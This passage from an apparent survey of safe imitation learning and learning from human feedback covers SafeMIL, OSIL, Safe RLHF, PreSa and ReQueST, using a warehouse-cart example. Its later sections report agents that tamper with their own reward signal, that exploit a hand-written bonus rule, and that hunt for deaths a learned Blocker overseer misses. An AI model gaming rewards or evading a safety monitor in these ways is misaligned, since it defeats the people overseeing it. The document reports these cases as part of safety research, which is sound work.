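On Walker, ten labelled failures reduced the share of runs that broke the limit from 22% to zero and the average cost of the worst tenth of runs from 531 to 125, without lowering the return. On the other tasks, SafeDICE was safer than the clone but still had a much higher cost than the safe demonstrators. On Button, the return also fell from 89 to 71 on a 100-point scale, because the safe demonstrators there had earned much less than the unsafe ones.

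### Which moment was unsafe?

A label on a whole run doesn't show which moment made it unsafe. A pass that ends against the door frame may contain a minute of good driving. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) deals with this by comparing large groups of runs, called bags. It draws K runs from the unsafe set and K from the mixture, and trains a network ĉ(s, a) to assign the unsafe bag the higher average total cost. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry formula, with predicted cost in place of reward.

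Comparing two single runs could easily give the wrong result, since the run from the mixture may also be unsafe. If 30% of the mixture is safe, a bag of one run has a 30% chance of containing a safe run, and a bag of eight has a 94% chance. The main experiments used bags of K = 128 runs, each a segment of only 5 or 10 steps. Some segments from the unsafe set are harmless, but a bag of that size from the unsafe set should still have a higher average than one from the mixture.

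SafeMIL then clones the mixture with a weight for each run of

exp(−(predicted cost of the run) / β)

With β at 0.5, a run with a predicted cost of 0.2 counts about 37 times as much as one with a predicted cost of 2.

The experiments used DSRL data with the costs and rewards removed. Each of the six tasks had 50 unsafe runs and 200 unlabelled ones. In the first three tasks, robots had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three they had to avoid hazards. The table shows each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy, which had learned from the true costs and rewards. T-REX learns a reward by assuming that runs from the unlabelled set are better than runs from the unsafe set.

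| Task | Clone of the mixture | SafeDICE | T-REX | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

*SafeMIL* was clearly the safest on the three speed tasks and on Goal, with returns at least 87% of the reference policy's. It did much worse than T-REX on Circle. On Button, every method had a lower cost than the reference policy, which suggests the reference was poor there.

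The mixture also separated safe from unsafe runs more cleanly than real data would. Burnwal and colleagues took the safe runs from the lowest-cost quarter of the data and the unsafe runs from the highest-cost quarter, leaving out everything in between. The safe runs had average costs of 10 to 16, and the unsafe runs 88 to 325. Real newcomers would produce many passes in the middle, such as one that brushes the rubber seal.

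### Steering away from cost

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, restore the runs of intermediate cost. Their mixture contains every DSRL run that earned more than half the maximum reward, regardless of cost. The unsafe set is 50 runs drawn from the 30% with the highest cost, subject to the same minimum reward.

| Task | Average cost, unsafe set | Average cost, mixture | Average return, unsafe set | Average return, mixture |
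|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 616 | 125 | 4,007 | 2,810 |
| Swimmer | 155 | 110 | 202 | 158 |
| Ant | 460 | 122 | 2,927 | 2,615 |
| Circle | 248 | 130 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Goal | 84 | 39 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| Button | 169 | 85 | 30.7 | 27.2 |

The unsafe runs had a higher return in every task, by 9% to 43%, so ranking runs by return alone would favour the unsafe ones.

OSIL learns a cost for each step by comparing segments from the two sets, again with the Bradley–Terry formula. A second loss gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. OSIL then learns Q_c(s, a), the expected future cost of taking an action and continuing with the current policy, and trains the policy to minimise

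average of −log π(a|s) over the mixture + α · average of Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))

where s₀ is a starting state. This resembles TD3+BC, with a cost to avoid instead of a reward to seek. The weight α rises when the policy's choices look more costly than the recorded ones. If they look worse by 1 unit, α is 2.7 times its base value.

SafeDICE and SafeMIL can only change how much weight each recording gets, whereas OSIL can move the policy away from a recorded action that leads to unsafe behavior. This helps if nearly every newcomer cuts a corner too closely. But it also brings back the problem of untried commands, since the policy may choose one whose cost the network has underestimated. The cloning term limits how far the policy can move from the recorded actions.

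Across the six tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best alternative and came close to CDT, which had access to the true costs and rewards. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to SafeDICE's assumption that every run is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

They also tested how much OSIL depends on the unsafe set. On Circle, safety gradually worsened as the set shrank from 50 runs to 20, 10 and 5, but OSIL still outperformed the other methods. It also did so when 20% of the "unsafe" runs were random draws from the mixture, although more mislabelling made it worse. The predicted cost of a run tracked the true cost well on three tasks and only partly on Swimmer, Goal and Button.

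### When a failure is worth more than another success

In the most important test for novice data, Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward runs to the unsafe set on Circle and Goal, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. There are many ways to do badly at a task, such as standing still, going in circles or heading the wrong way, and a small set of runs can't cover them all. Runs that are useless but not dangerous then outnumber the dangerous ones in the unsafe set.

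Newcomers produce both dangerous runs and runs that are merely poor. If someone drives purposefully and clips the frame, the recording shows where the limit is. A recording of someone getting lost among the shelves mostly shows that they were lost, and putting it in the unsafe set could hide the recordings that do show the limit. The warehouse should therefore judge whether each run was dangerous separately from whether it was any good.

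Failures sorted this way can be cheap. If newcomers touch the frame on a fifth of their passes and each pass takes a minute, 250 passes would provide about 50 failures, as many as OSIL used. The driving would take just over four hours and cost $83. The same money would pay for 50 minutes of a trained driver's time, or about 50 more clean passes, and the warehouse already has many of those. If the drivers' 20 hours cover the normal route well, the failures are probably more useful, even counting the few hours needed to watch the newcomers' recordings.

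The evidence for this comes from programs that broke a limit in a consistent way, so people's failures may be less informative. The demonstrated failures also have to include the right hazards, because examples of a cart scraping a door frame won't teach it about the loading bay. If one kind of accident makes up 2% of unsafe runs, a set of 50 runs has a 36% chance of missing it, and a set of ten has an 82% chance.

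More expert driving is more useful to collect than more failures when the cart lacks a safe way to do something, such as straightening up after a bad approach. Failures show what to avoid, but all three methods still need some good driving in the data to copy. Expert data are also the only acceptable choice when a failure could injure someone. Nobody should record collisions in the loading bay to teach a cart to stay out of it, especially when an engineer could mark the bay off limits on the cart's map.

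## Learning safety from labels and crowd preferences

The warehouse can also collect data about danger by asking people to judge its existing recordings, so nobody has to drive dangerously again. The usefulness of their answers depends on what they are asked.

Suppose ten annotators compare two passes by a warehouse cart. In the first, the cart takes 12 seconds and comes within 10 centimetres of someone's foot. In the second, it takes 20 seconds and stays a metre away. Asked which pass was better, six out of ten choose the fast one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward that is 0.41 higher for the fast pass, which doesn't record that all ten noticed the near miss. A policy trained on this reward would learn to drive close to people's feet. If the annotators had been asked which pass was safer, all ten might have chosen the slow one.

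Combining helpfulness and safety into one question also makes crowd workers' judgements less consistent. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to compare answers from a language model. The workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time about safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. If these were two-way choices with independent errors, the rates would correspond to individual accuracies of about 81%, 79% and 74%. In sample checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

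Helpfulness can't be used as a measure of safety either. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset labelled in the same way, the learned reward for helpfulness had no significant correlation with the safety label. But Dai and colleagues found that workers could struggle to distinguish helpfulness from safety, and wrote guides with explanations and examples to help them.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

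Safe RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) keeps the two judgements apart throughout training:

1. Workers mark each answer as safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. A cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels.
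4. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost under a limit.

For a pair in which answer A is the more harmful, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term compares the two answers, so it can only determine the difference between their costs. At the warehouse, costs of 1 for a brush and 4 for a crash would fit the comparisons as well as costs of −4 and −1. The other two terms push harmful behaviour above zero and safe behaviour below it, which makes zero the boundary between them.

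The last step looks for a policy that will

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin. Training maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), and the multiplier λ changes as training goes on:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d)

Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. The update raises λ to 1.08, so harm counts for more in the next round. If the next policy is 2 below the limit, λ falls to 0.99. Training also divides the objective by 1 + λ, so reward and cost have equal weight when λ is 1, and cost has 80% of the weight when λ is 4.

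This removes the need to guess a fixed penalty for touching the door frame. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none handled the trade-off as well as an adjustable weight. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers to their test questions fell from 53% to about 2%.

The limit still applies only to an average, and because the learned cost can be negative, very safe passes can now cancel out a crash. Nine passes with a cost of −1 and one crash with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is within a limit of zero. A count of touches can't go below zero, so it wouldn't allow this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and replaces the average constraint with one that should hold with high confidence.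 *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Neither change would help much if the cost model were wrong.

### Why rankings can understate rare harm

A cost model can rank every pass correctly and still underestimate the average number of contacts. Suppose the cart makes nine passes without contact, but on the tenth it hits the frame, bounces into a shelf and scrapes along it, for a total of 20 contacts. The average is 2 per pass, twice a limit of 1. To match the comparisons, the model only has to rate the tenth pass as worse than the others. If it estimates 5 contacts for that pass and none for the rest, the average comes out at 0.5 and the policy appears to meet the limit.

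Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this is a common problem because one violation often leads to others. They change the loss for a run marked unsafe from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ). If the model currently estimates a run's cost at 1, setting δ = 2 increases the size of the gradient raising that estimate from 0.27 to 0.73. They prove that this change makes high cost estimates more common, and report better safety and reward than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

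The safety labels are still yes or no, so the extra push applies to a light scrape as well as to the 20-contact pass. Too large a δ would probably make the cart needlessly cautious. An engineer's rough estimate of severity might be more useful here than many more yes-or-no labels.

### Learning a policy without a reward or cost model

Safe RLHF treats a language model's whole answer as a single decision. A cart makes hundreds of linked decisions in one pass, and errors in the learned reward and cost models can build up. To avoid this, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) introduces PreSa, which skips both models and learns the policy directly from pairs of short clips. For each pair, people say which clip did the task better and whether each clip was safe, but they don't have to rank the clips by harm.

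PreSa first clones all the recordings to get a reference policy, π_ref. It then gives each clip a score:

S(clip) = sum over its steps of log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the clone to do what the clip shows. Training looks for the π that will

minimise the average of −log P(A over B), where people preferred A

subject to the average of p(label) ≥ δ

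The two probabilities are

P(A over B) = exp(k₁·S(A)) / (exp(k₁·S(A)) + exp(k₁·S(B)))

p(label) = σ( y · (k₂·S(clip) − z) )

Here y is +1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one, z is the average of k₂·S over all the clips, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed settings. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the score S in place of a reward, so the policy can fit people's choices only by making the preferred behaviour more likely. The constraint treats the same policy as a safety classifier, which should score safe clips above the average and unsafe ones below it.

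If the clone gives each recorded command in a ten-step clip a probability of 20% and the new policy gives it 30%, the clip's score is 4.05. With k₂ = 1 and z = 1, p(label) is 95% if people marked the clip safe and 5% if they marked it unsafe. If they marked it unsafe, the policy has to make those commands less likely. A multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF strengthens the constraint whenever the average p(label) falls below δ, which was 0.9 or 0.95 in the main experiments.

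δ = 0.95 measures how well the policy's scores match labels on old recordings. It doesn't mean the policy is safe 95% of the time. Gong and colleagues prove that the match will be similar on new clips. One part of their error bound is about 0.01 with 20,000 labelled clips, and the other depends on how flexible the policy network is. But the proof applies only if the new clips come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover what the cart does once it drives itself.

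### How safe the policies were

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on the DSRL benchmark. For each task, a program chose 10,000 pairs of clips and labelled them using the recorded rewards and costs. An adapted version of Safe RLHF learned reward and cost models from feedback on the same data, and the models' output was passed to CDT, the cost-aware method from the DSRL tests. A third policy was trained to clone only the safe runs, identified from their true costs.

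The table gives average reward, then average cost. The cost limit is 1. The first three rows cover the tasks the researchers chose as representative, and the last three cover all 38 tasks.

| Tasks | PreSa | Adapted Safe RLHF | Clone of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 tasks | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.27 / 0.63 |
| BulletGym, 4 tasks | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.41 / 0.86 |
| MetaDrive (driving), 3 tasks | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
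| SafetyGym, all 21 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| BulletGym, all 8 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

PreSa was safer than the adapted Safe RLHF in every task family, but it earned less reward. On the representative tasks, its reward was lower by nearly half in BulletGym, by almost a third in MetaDrive and by very little in SafetyGym. PreSa also looks safer on the representative SafetyGym tasks than on the full set of 21, where its average cost was above the limit, partly because two running robots far exceeded their speed limits, with costs of 5.89 and 4.11.

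Cloning the safe runs did better than PreSa on both measures in SafetyGym. It had the advantage of access to the true costs, but a warehouse that can reliably tell which whole runs were safe has good reason to try this first. Using whole runs seems to matter. Cloning safe clips instead, with the same labels as PreSa, gave an average cost of 1.20 on the ten SafetyGym tasks. A clip can count as safe just because it stops before a collision.

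More feedback mostly improved safety. On the eight BulletGym tasks, PreSa's average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500, 0.84 with 2,000 and 0.81 with 10,000, while its reward stayed between 0.41 and 0.43. Two thousand pairs require 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 safety labels, which would take one person about eight hours at 750 answers an hour.

Comparisons that favour a dangerous clip can be useful, as long as training also includes the clip's safety label. Such a clip can still show how to get through a doorway, for example. When Gong and colleagues removed pairs in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe, the BulletGym reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77.

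They also ran a small test with real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. In separate sessions, people judged which clip did the task better, whether each clip was safe, and which clip was better overall. Evaluators then watched the trained policies drive without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 85% of PreSa's driving safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a policy trained on the overall preferences alone.

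Comparing 85% with 77% directly tests separate questions against a combined one. The result favors separate questions, but the test used only 10 drives per method for each of three training runs. If that was the number for each task, the 8-point gap is about the size of the random error. PreSa also received more information about each pair, so some of the gain may come from having more labels. At 85%, roughly one drive in seven was still unsafe.

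### When the safety labels are wrong

Gong and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels to see how labeling mistakes affect the policy. The table shows PreSa's reward and cost on two tasks, a rolling ball (BallRun) and a flying drone (DroneCircle).

| Labels flipped | BallRun | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
| 10% of safety labels | 0.21 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.92 |
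| 20% of safety labels | 0.24 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 1.20 |
| 30% of safety labels | 0.29 / 1.49 | 0.61 / 1.41 |
| 30% of preferences | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.40 |

As the safety labels got worse, the reward rose while the policy exceeded the safety cost limit, so anyone who watched only task performance would have thought the policy was improving. Wrong preferences instead cut the reward on DroneCircle by two thirds and also lowered the cost. With wrong safety labels, the cost on a third task rose but stayed well under the limit, and on a fourth it hardly changed.

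The share of dangerous clips in the data helps explain the damage. Under the strictest limit on BallRun, only 4,045 of the 20,000 clips were truly safe. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about 2,830 of those labeled safe and adds about 4,790 dangerous ones, so 63% of the clips labeled safe are dangerous.

The same error rate would have a different effect at the warehouse, where most passes are probably safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passes are dangerous and annotators get 10% of the labels wrong. The "safe" group then contains only 5 dangerous passes out of 860, but 95 of the 140 passes in the "unsafe" group are harmless. The cart would be more likely to become too cautious than to take too many risks. PreSa gives the two groups different weights to correct for such imbalances. Without the weights, the average cost on four BulletGym tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72.

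### Different goals, the same dislike of danger

The warehouse may also have old comparisons from people whom nobody asked about safety. Some wanted a fast cart and others a gentle one, and there is no record of who wanted what, but presumably none of them wanted it to hit anyone. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover that shared aversion and use it in new tasks. They split each person's reward into two parts:

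r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

where z stands for what the person wants, and r_share is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for anything else. Every safe run ranks above every unsafe run, for every person, if

K > 2 · L · m

where L is the number of steps and m is the largest personal reward or penalty for a single step. The proof is short. The worst possible safe run is worth −L·m to someone, and the best possible unsafe run is worth L·m − K at most. With 100 steps and personal rewards of up to 0.01 a step, K has to be more than 2. A single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from such a crowd will then also rank all safe runs above all unsafe ones.

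This condition is demanding. Each person must prefer the worst possible safe pass, by their own standards, to an otherwise perfect one with a single violation. Someone who would accept a brush against the seal to save a minute doesn't meet it. However, the condition is sufficient rather than necessary. Meeting it in one of Lin and Brown's tasks would require a K above 128, but they used 10 because larger penalties made it harder for their agents to explore. The learned reward still scored safe runs higher than unsafe ones.

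Even when a reward model ranks unsafe runs correctly, the largest group of annotators determines much of how it ranks the safe ones. A model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks each run by how often annotators prefer it to the others. Suppose ten of eleven annotators like speed, one likes gentleness, and they compare a fast pass, a medium pass, a gentle pass and a crash. On average, the fast pass beats 2.8 of the other three runs, the medium pass 2.0, the gentle pass 1.2 and the crash none. The crash correctly ranks last, but the safe passes follow the majority's order. If the warehouse later adds this learned reward to a task reward for carrying glass, the learned reward will favor a faster cart.

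The warehouse would also have to choose how much weight to give the crowd's reward. If the weight is too low, the cart ignores safety, and if it is too high, the cart pursues the majority's old goal instead of the new task.

### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown avoid adding the two rewards together. They learn safe ways of behaving from the crowd and let the new task choose among them:

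1. Give a network 16 comparisons by the same person. Train it to summarise them in four numbers, z′, which stand for what that person seems to want.
2. Train a reward model that takes z′ as an input, then use IQL to train a policy that also takes z′. Each value of z′ now produces a skill, such as driving fast without hitting anything. A second version learns the skills directly from the comparisons, much as PreSa does.
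3. For the new task, freeze the skills and train another policy to pick a value of z′ at every step. It receives only the new task's reward, plus a penalty for picking values far from the typical range.

The final policy combines skills and can't choose steering commands directly. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, combinations of skills should too, even though nobody has told the policy which actions are unsafe.

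That argument has some gaps. The proof assumes that a safe way forward always exists, but if one skill steers left around a pallet and another steers right, switching between them at every step could take the cart straight ahead until a collision is unavoidable. The argument can also fail when the limit is on total cost. Lin and Brown show this with two skills that each respect a limit of 1. The first has a cost of 1 in its first step and the second has a cost of 1 in its second step, so a policy that switches from the first to the second after one step has a total cost of 2. Keeping each skill for longer helps but makes the policy less flexible.

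A careless group of annotators would be a bigger problem. The final policy is trained only for task reward, so if some annotators tolerate near misses and their skill is faster, training would favor that skill. Lin and Brown's extension to people with different tolerances sets the shared standard at the most permissive person's limit.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 equals the reward of a policy trained with the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of a policy trained on the task reward alone.

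| Training signal | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and pooled crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned with IQL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward and a reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills removed 97% to 98% of the cost and kept most of the reward that a safe policy could earn. Results were weaker on a task with randomly placed hazards, where the IQL version still had 17% of the cost of the policy trained on the task reward alone. Comparisons made on safety alone (last row) gave slightly better results than either version of the skills, with a simpler method. Extracting safety from mixed preferences therefore makes more sense for existing data than for new data, which can be collected by asking about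 safety directly.

The skills' results also changed little when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. With the IQL version, reward fell from 0.94 to 0.92 and cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03. With the other version, reward fell from 0.92 to 0.91 and cost rose from 0.02 to 0.04. With the pooled reward, averaged over ten weights, reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. A well-tuned weight would do better than this average, which includes some poor choices, but to tune it, the warehouse would have to measure how unsafe each policy was.

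All the labels came from programs that applied known rewards. The main tests used 80,000 comparisons for each goal, which would take one person about 107 hours at 750 an hour. With fewer comparisons, safety suffered more than task performance. Random errors in the labels also reduced safety but left the task reward largely intact. Lin and Brown suggest that these errors hide the safety signal without making the skills less varied. They say it is an open question whether real people's preferences contain the shared safety standard that the method needs.

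### What a crowd can see

A crowd is a reasonable source of labels for visible events with a clear rule, such as a collision or a wheel crossing a line. The Uni-RLHF crowd had such a rule for driving clips, and its labels closely matched those of experts. People can also give such labels while a machine is running. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop the robot when its behaviour becomes unsafe, which is simpler than taking over the controls. At the warehouse, a newcomer who can't steer well could still press a stop button, and the time of the press would show roughly when the trouble began.

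A majority vote may be the wrong way to combine safety labels. Suppose three newcomers watch each of 1,000 passes, 50 of which include a touch. Each newcomer independently catches 80% of touches and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean passes. A majority vote would miss about five touches. If an inspector instead watched every pass that at least one newcomer flagged, the three together would miss fewer than one touch on average, and the inspector would watch about 185 passes instead of 1,000.

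Delayed harm is harder to label because the evidence may not be in the clip. At ten commands a second, a clip of 64 steps lasts 6.4 seconds. If a sharp turn loosens a strap and the load falls a minute later, every annotator will mark the turn as safe. Technical harm may also be missing from the video. Repeated light knocks might crack a wheel bearing, and a mechanic could detect the crack from a vibration log, but nobody could see it in the clip.

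Experts would probably do better on hazards like these, but the experiments above don't test this. The people in Gong and colleagues' study judged short driving clips in which the main danger was a collision, and Lin and Brown used no human labels. Expertise alone wouldn't be enough, because a mechanic who sees only the same six seconds of video can't detect the cracked bearing. The warehouse would also have to provide longer recordings, sensor logs or inspection reports.

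A label from an inspection report may apply to a whole run or even a whole shift. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using labels on complete runs to learn which steps broke a constraint. A mechanic could mark the runs that ended with a damaged bearing, and a method of this kind could look for knocks common to those runs. It would need enough runs with and without damage to distinguish the knocks from everything else that happened.

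Experts can also give a crowd a visible sign of a technical hazard to look for. An engineer might work out that a tall load becomes unstable when it leans by more than a hand's width, and ask newcomers to mark every pass where that happens. Dai and colleagues divided the work similarly when they gave crowd workers 14 categories of harm to check. An hour of the engineer's time could improve thousands of labels, but the labels would cover only the hazards the engineer thought of. A box for "something else looked dangerous" would let the newcomers report others.

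## Gathering human data without unsafe exploration

Labelling old recordings endangers nobody, although people may have been in danger when the recordings were made. If the warehouse's newcomers touch the door frame on a fifth of their one-minute passes, they will touch it 1,200 times in their 100 hours of driving, before any policy training begins.

A cart that learned by trial and error could do far more damage. Without other information, an agent has to try a dangerous action, or a similar one, to find out that it is bad. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to collect apples on a simulated platform. Even in the best case, the agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay on.

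Agents can also forget which actions to avoid, because once they rarely make a mistake, they see few new examples of its consequences. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) penalised an agent playing Pong whenever it chose to move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in a game. After mastering Pong, the agent still tried the move about 12 times per 1,000 games while training continued. It stopped completely only when the researchers froze its network and removed the randomness from its choices.

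### Moving the danger into a simulator

ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, lets an agent learn about danger from imagined events. In the version that Rahtz and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. People explore the real environment as thoroughly as they can while staying out of danger.
2. A network learns from their recordings to predict what the camera will show after each action. This network is the simulator.
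3. The simulator produces clips of events that never happened, such as the cart driving into the door frame.
4. People judge the clips, and a reward model learns from their judgements.
5. The simulator produces new clips that probe the reward model for mistakes. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until people are satisfied.
6. In the real environment, the agent simulates many possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first part of that sequence, then plans again.

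For step 5, Reddy and colleagues search for the clip τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a judgement of the clip would be, p is how plausible the clip is according to the simulator, and λ balances the two. They use four versions of J. One favours clips on which several reward models disagree, and another favours clips unlike any that people have already judged. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, which can expose a loophole before the agent exploits it in reality. The fourth looks for the lowest, so that people can check what the model thinks is dangerous.

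In a simple navigation test, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any state during reward learning. Agents whose reward models learned only from real movement failed 75% of the time. The test was set up to favour ReQueST, since the training agents started far from the trap and the final agents started next to it. A program stood in for the human judge, and the simulator learned from random movement, which could itself cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues point out that one simulator can serve many later tasks, and that safe human demonstrations could replace the random movement.

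### Twenty contractors and three apples

Rahtz and colleagues tested this with real people in 2022. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the platform (160 person-hours in total) and recorded about 15,000 short runs. Judging the imagined clips took another 10 person-hours.

The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its attempts, while an agent trained with the standard algorithm eventually ate all three. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with the standard algorithm.

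In a second environment, the danger was that the agent could tamper with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks indicated how much reward the agent had earned, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard algorithm pushed the blocks apart, which set its reward permanently high, and it collected hardly any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the platform in the first environment.

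The simulator was the weak point. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) note that newer simulators of this kind stay stable for longer, but that the work that improved them relied on the true reward or on potentially unsafe data collection.

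Planning was also far too slow for a moving cart. The agent simulated 128 sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and then planned again. A 15-second run took about 15 minutes of computing on 50 machines.

Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment, because tests on held-out judgements predicted performance poorly. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. A warehouse using this procedure would have to test several flawed policies near its door frame.

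### Sketching a reward

The contractors judged clips by drawing a reward sketch, a curve showing how well the agent is doing at each moment. The clip played forwards or backwards as they moved the mouse, and they could redraw the curve until it looked right. The instructions set the curve's height at 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and 10 for one within reach. If the agent came too close to the edge, the curve had to drop straight to −10.

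For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with three labels: "good" for eating an apple, "unsafe" for being near the edge and "neutral" for everything else. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed an apple being eaten, so the "good" label rarely applied. A sketch gave useful information whenever an apple was in view, much as a dense reward does.

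The advantage doesn't obviously extend to safety. Contractors weren't allowed to draw values between 0 and −10, so they could only use a sketch to show whether something was dangerous, as they could with a label. For the cart, a sketch could help show how to approach the doorway, but a "too close" label might be enough to keep it away from the frame.

Judges also have to sketch consistently, because a height of 5 has to mean the same distance in every clip. The sketches didn't fully specify the task. An agent that followed them would have walked up to an apple and stayed there, so the researchers wrote a rule that gave a large bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

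### Accidents by the people collecting data

Every fall during ReQueST's training happened while a contractor was exploring. The standard algorithm fell at least 900 times, so even a twentyfold reduction leaves about 45 falls.

Some of these were probably avoidable. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent them and suggest paying contractors to be more careful. The controls probably contributed, because the software randomly varied how far each key press moved the agent so that the simulator would learn about movements of every size. The instructions also told people to visit the edges and view everything from many angles. Thorough coverage conflicts with caution here, since the most useful recordings for learning where the edge is are the ones made close to it.

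The simulator could be trained without examples of falls. When the researchers removed every run that contained one, retrained the simulator and collected new sketches, the final agent was about as safe as before. People had marked the area near the edge as bad, and the agent kept away from it. The warehouse could likewise discard every recording in which someone hits the frame, but the frame would still be damaged.

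This works only if danger is visible before an accident happens. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises. Another way to avoid extra accidents is to record people doing work they would do anyway. Warehouse staff already push trolleys through the doorway, but recordings of them would mostly show the usual route.

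Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced step 5's search for informative clips with a person who drives the simulated car and goes off the road on purpose. In a racing game, ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied all the clips they needed, whereas ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each clip while the judge waited. People then compared pairs of clips and said whether each clip was safe. A clip preferred because the other was unsafe got a label of 1, and a clip preferred for any other reason got 0.75. The resulting car slowed down for bends and drove on the grass less often than cars trained on plain preferences, but it also scored lower.

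They report no unsafe events during training, but this count excludes the 600 drives that someone had already recorded in the original game, some of them deliberately unsafe. For real machines, they propose staging unsafe events under controlled conditions, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into a foam barrier.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Another approach lets the agent explore the real environment while a person watches and can block its actions. Saunders and colleagues slowed down three Atari games, and one of the researchers watched every frame of the first 4.5 hours of training on each. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a "catastrophe", the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person permanently.

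In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001 but never reached zero. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the level, so it kept searching for ways to die that the Blocker failed to recognise. It got past one early version of the Blocker by running along the top of the screen to a corner and waiting there for its pursuer.

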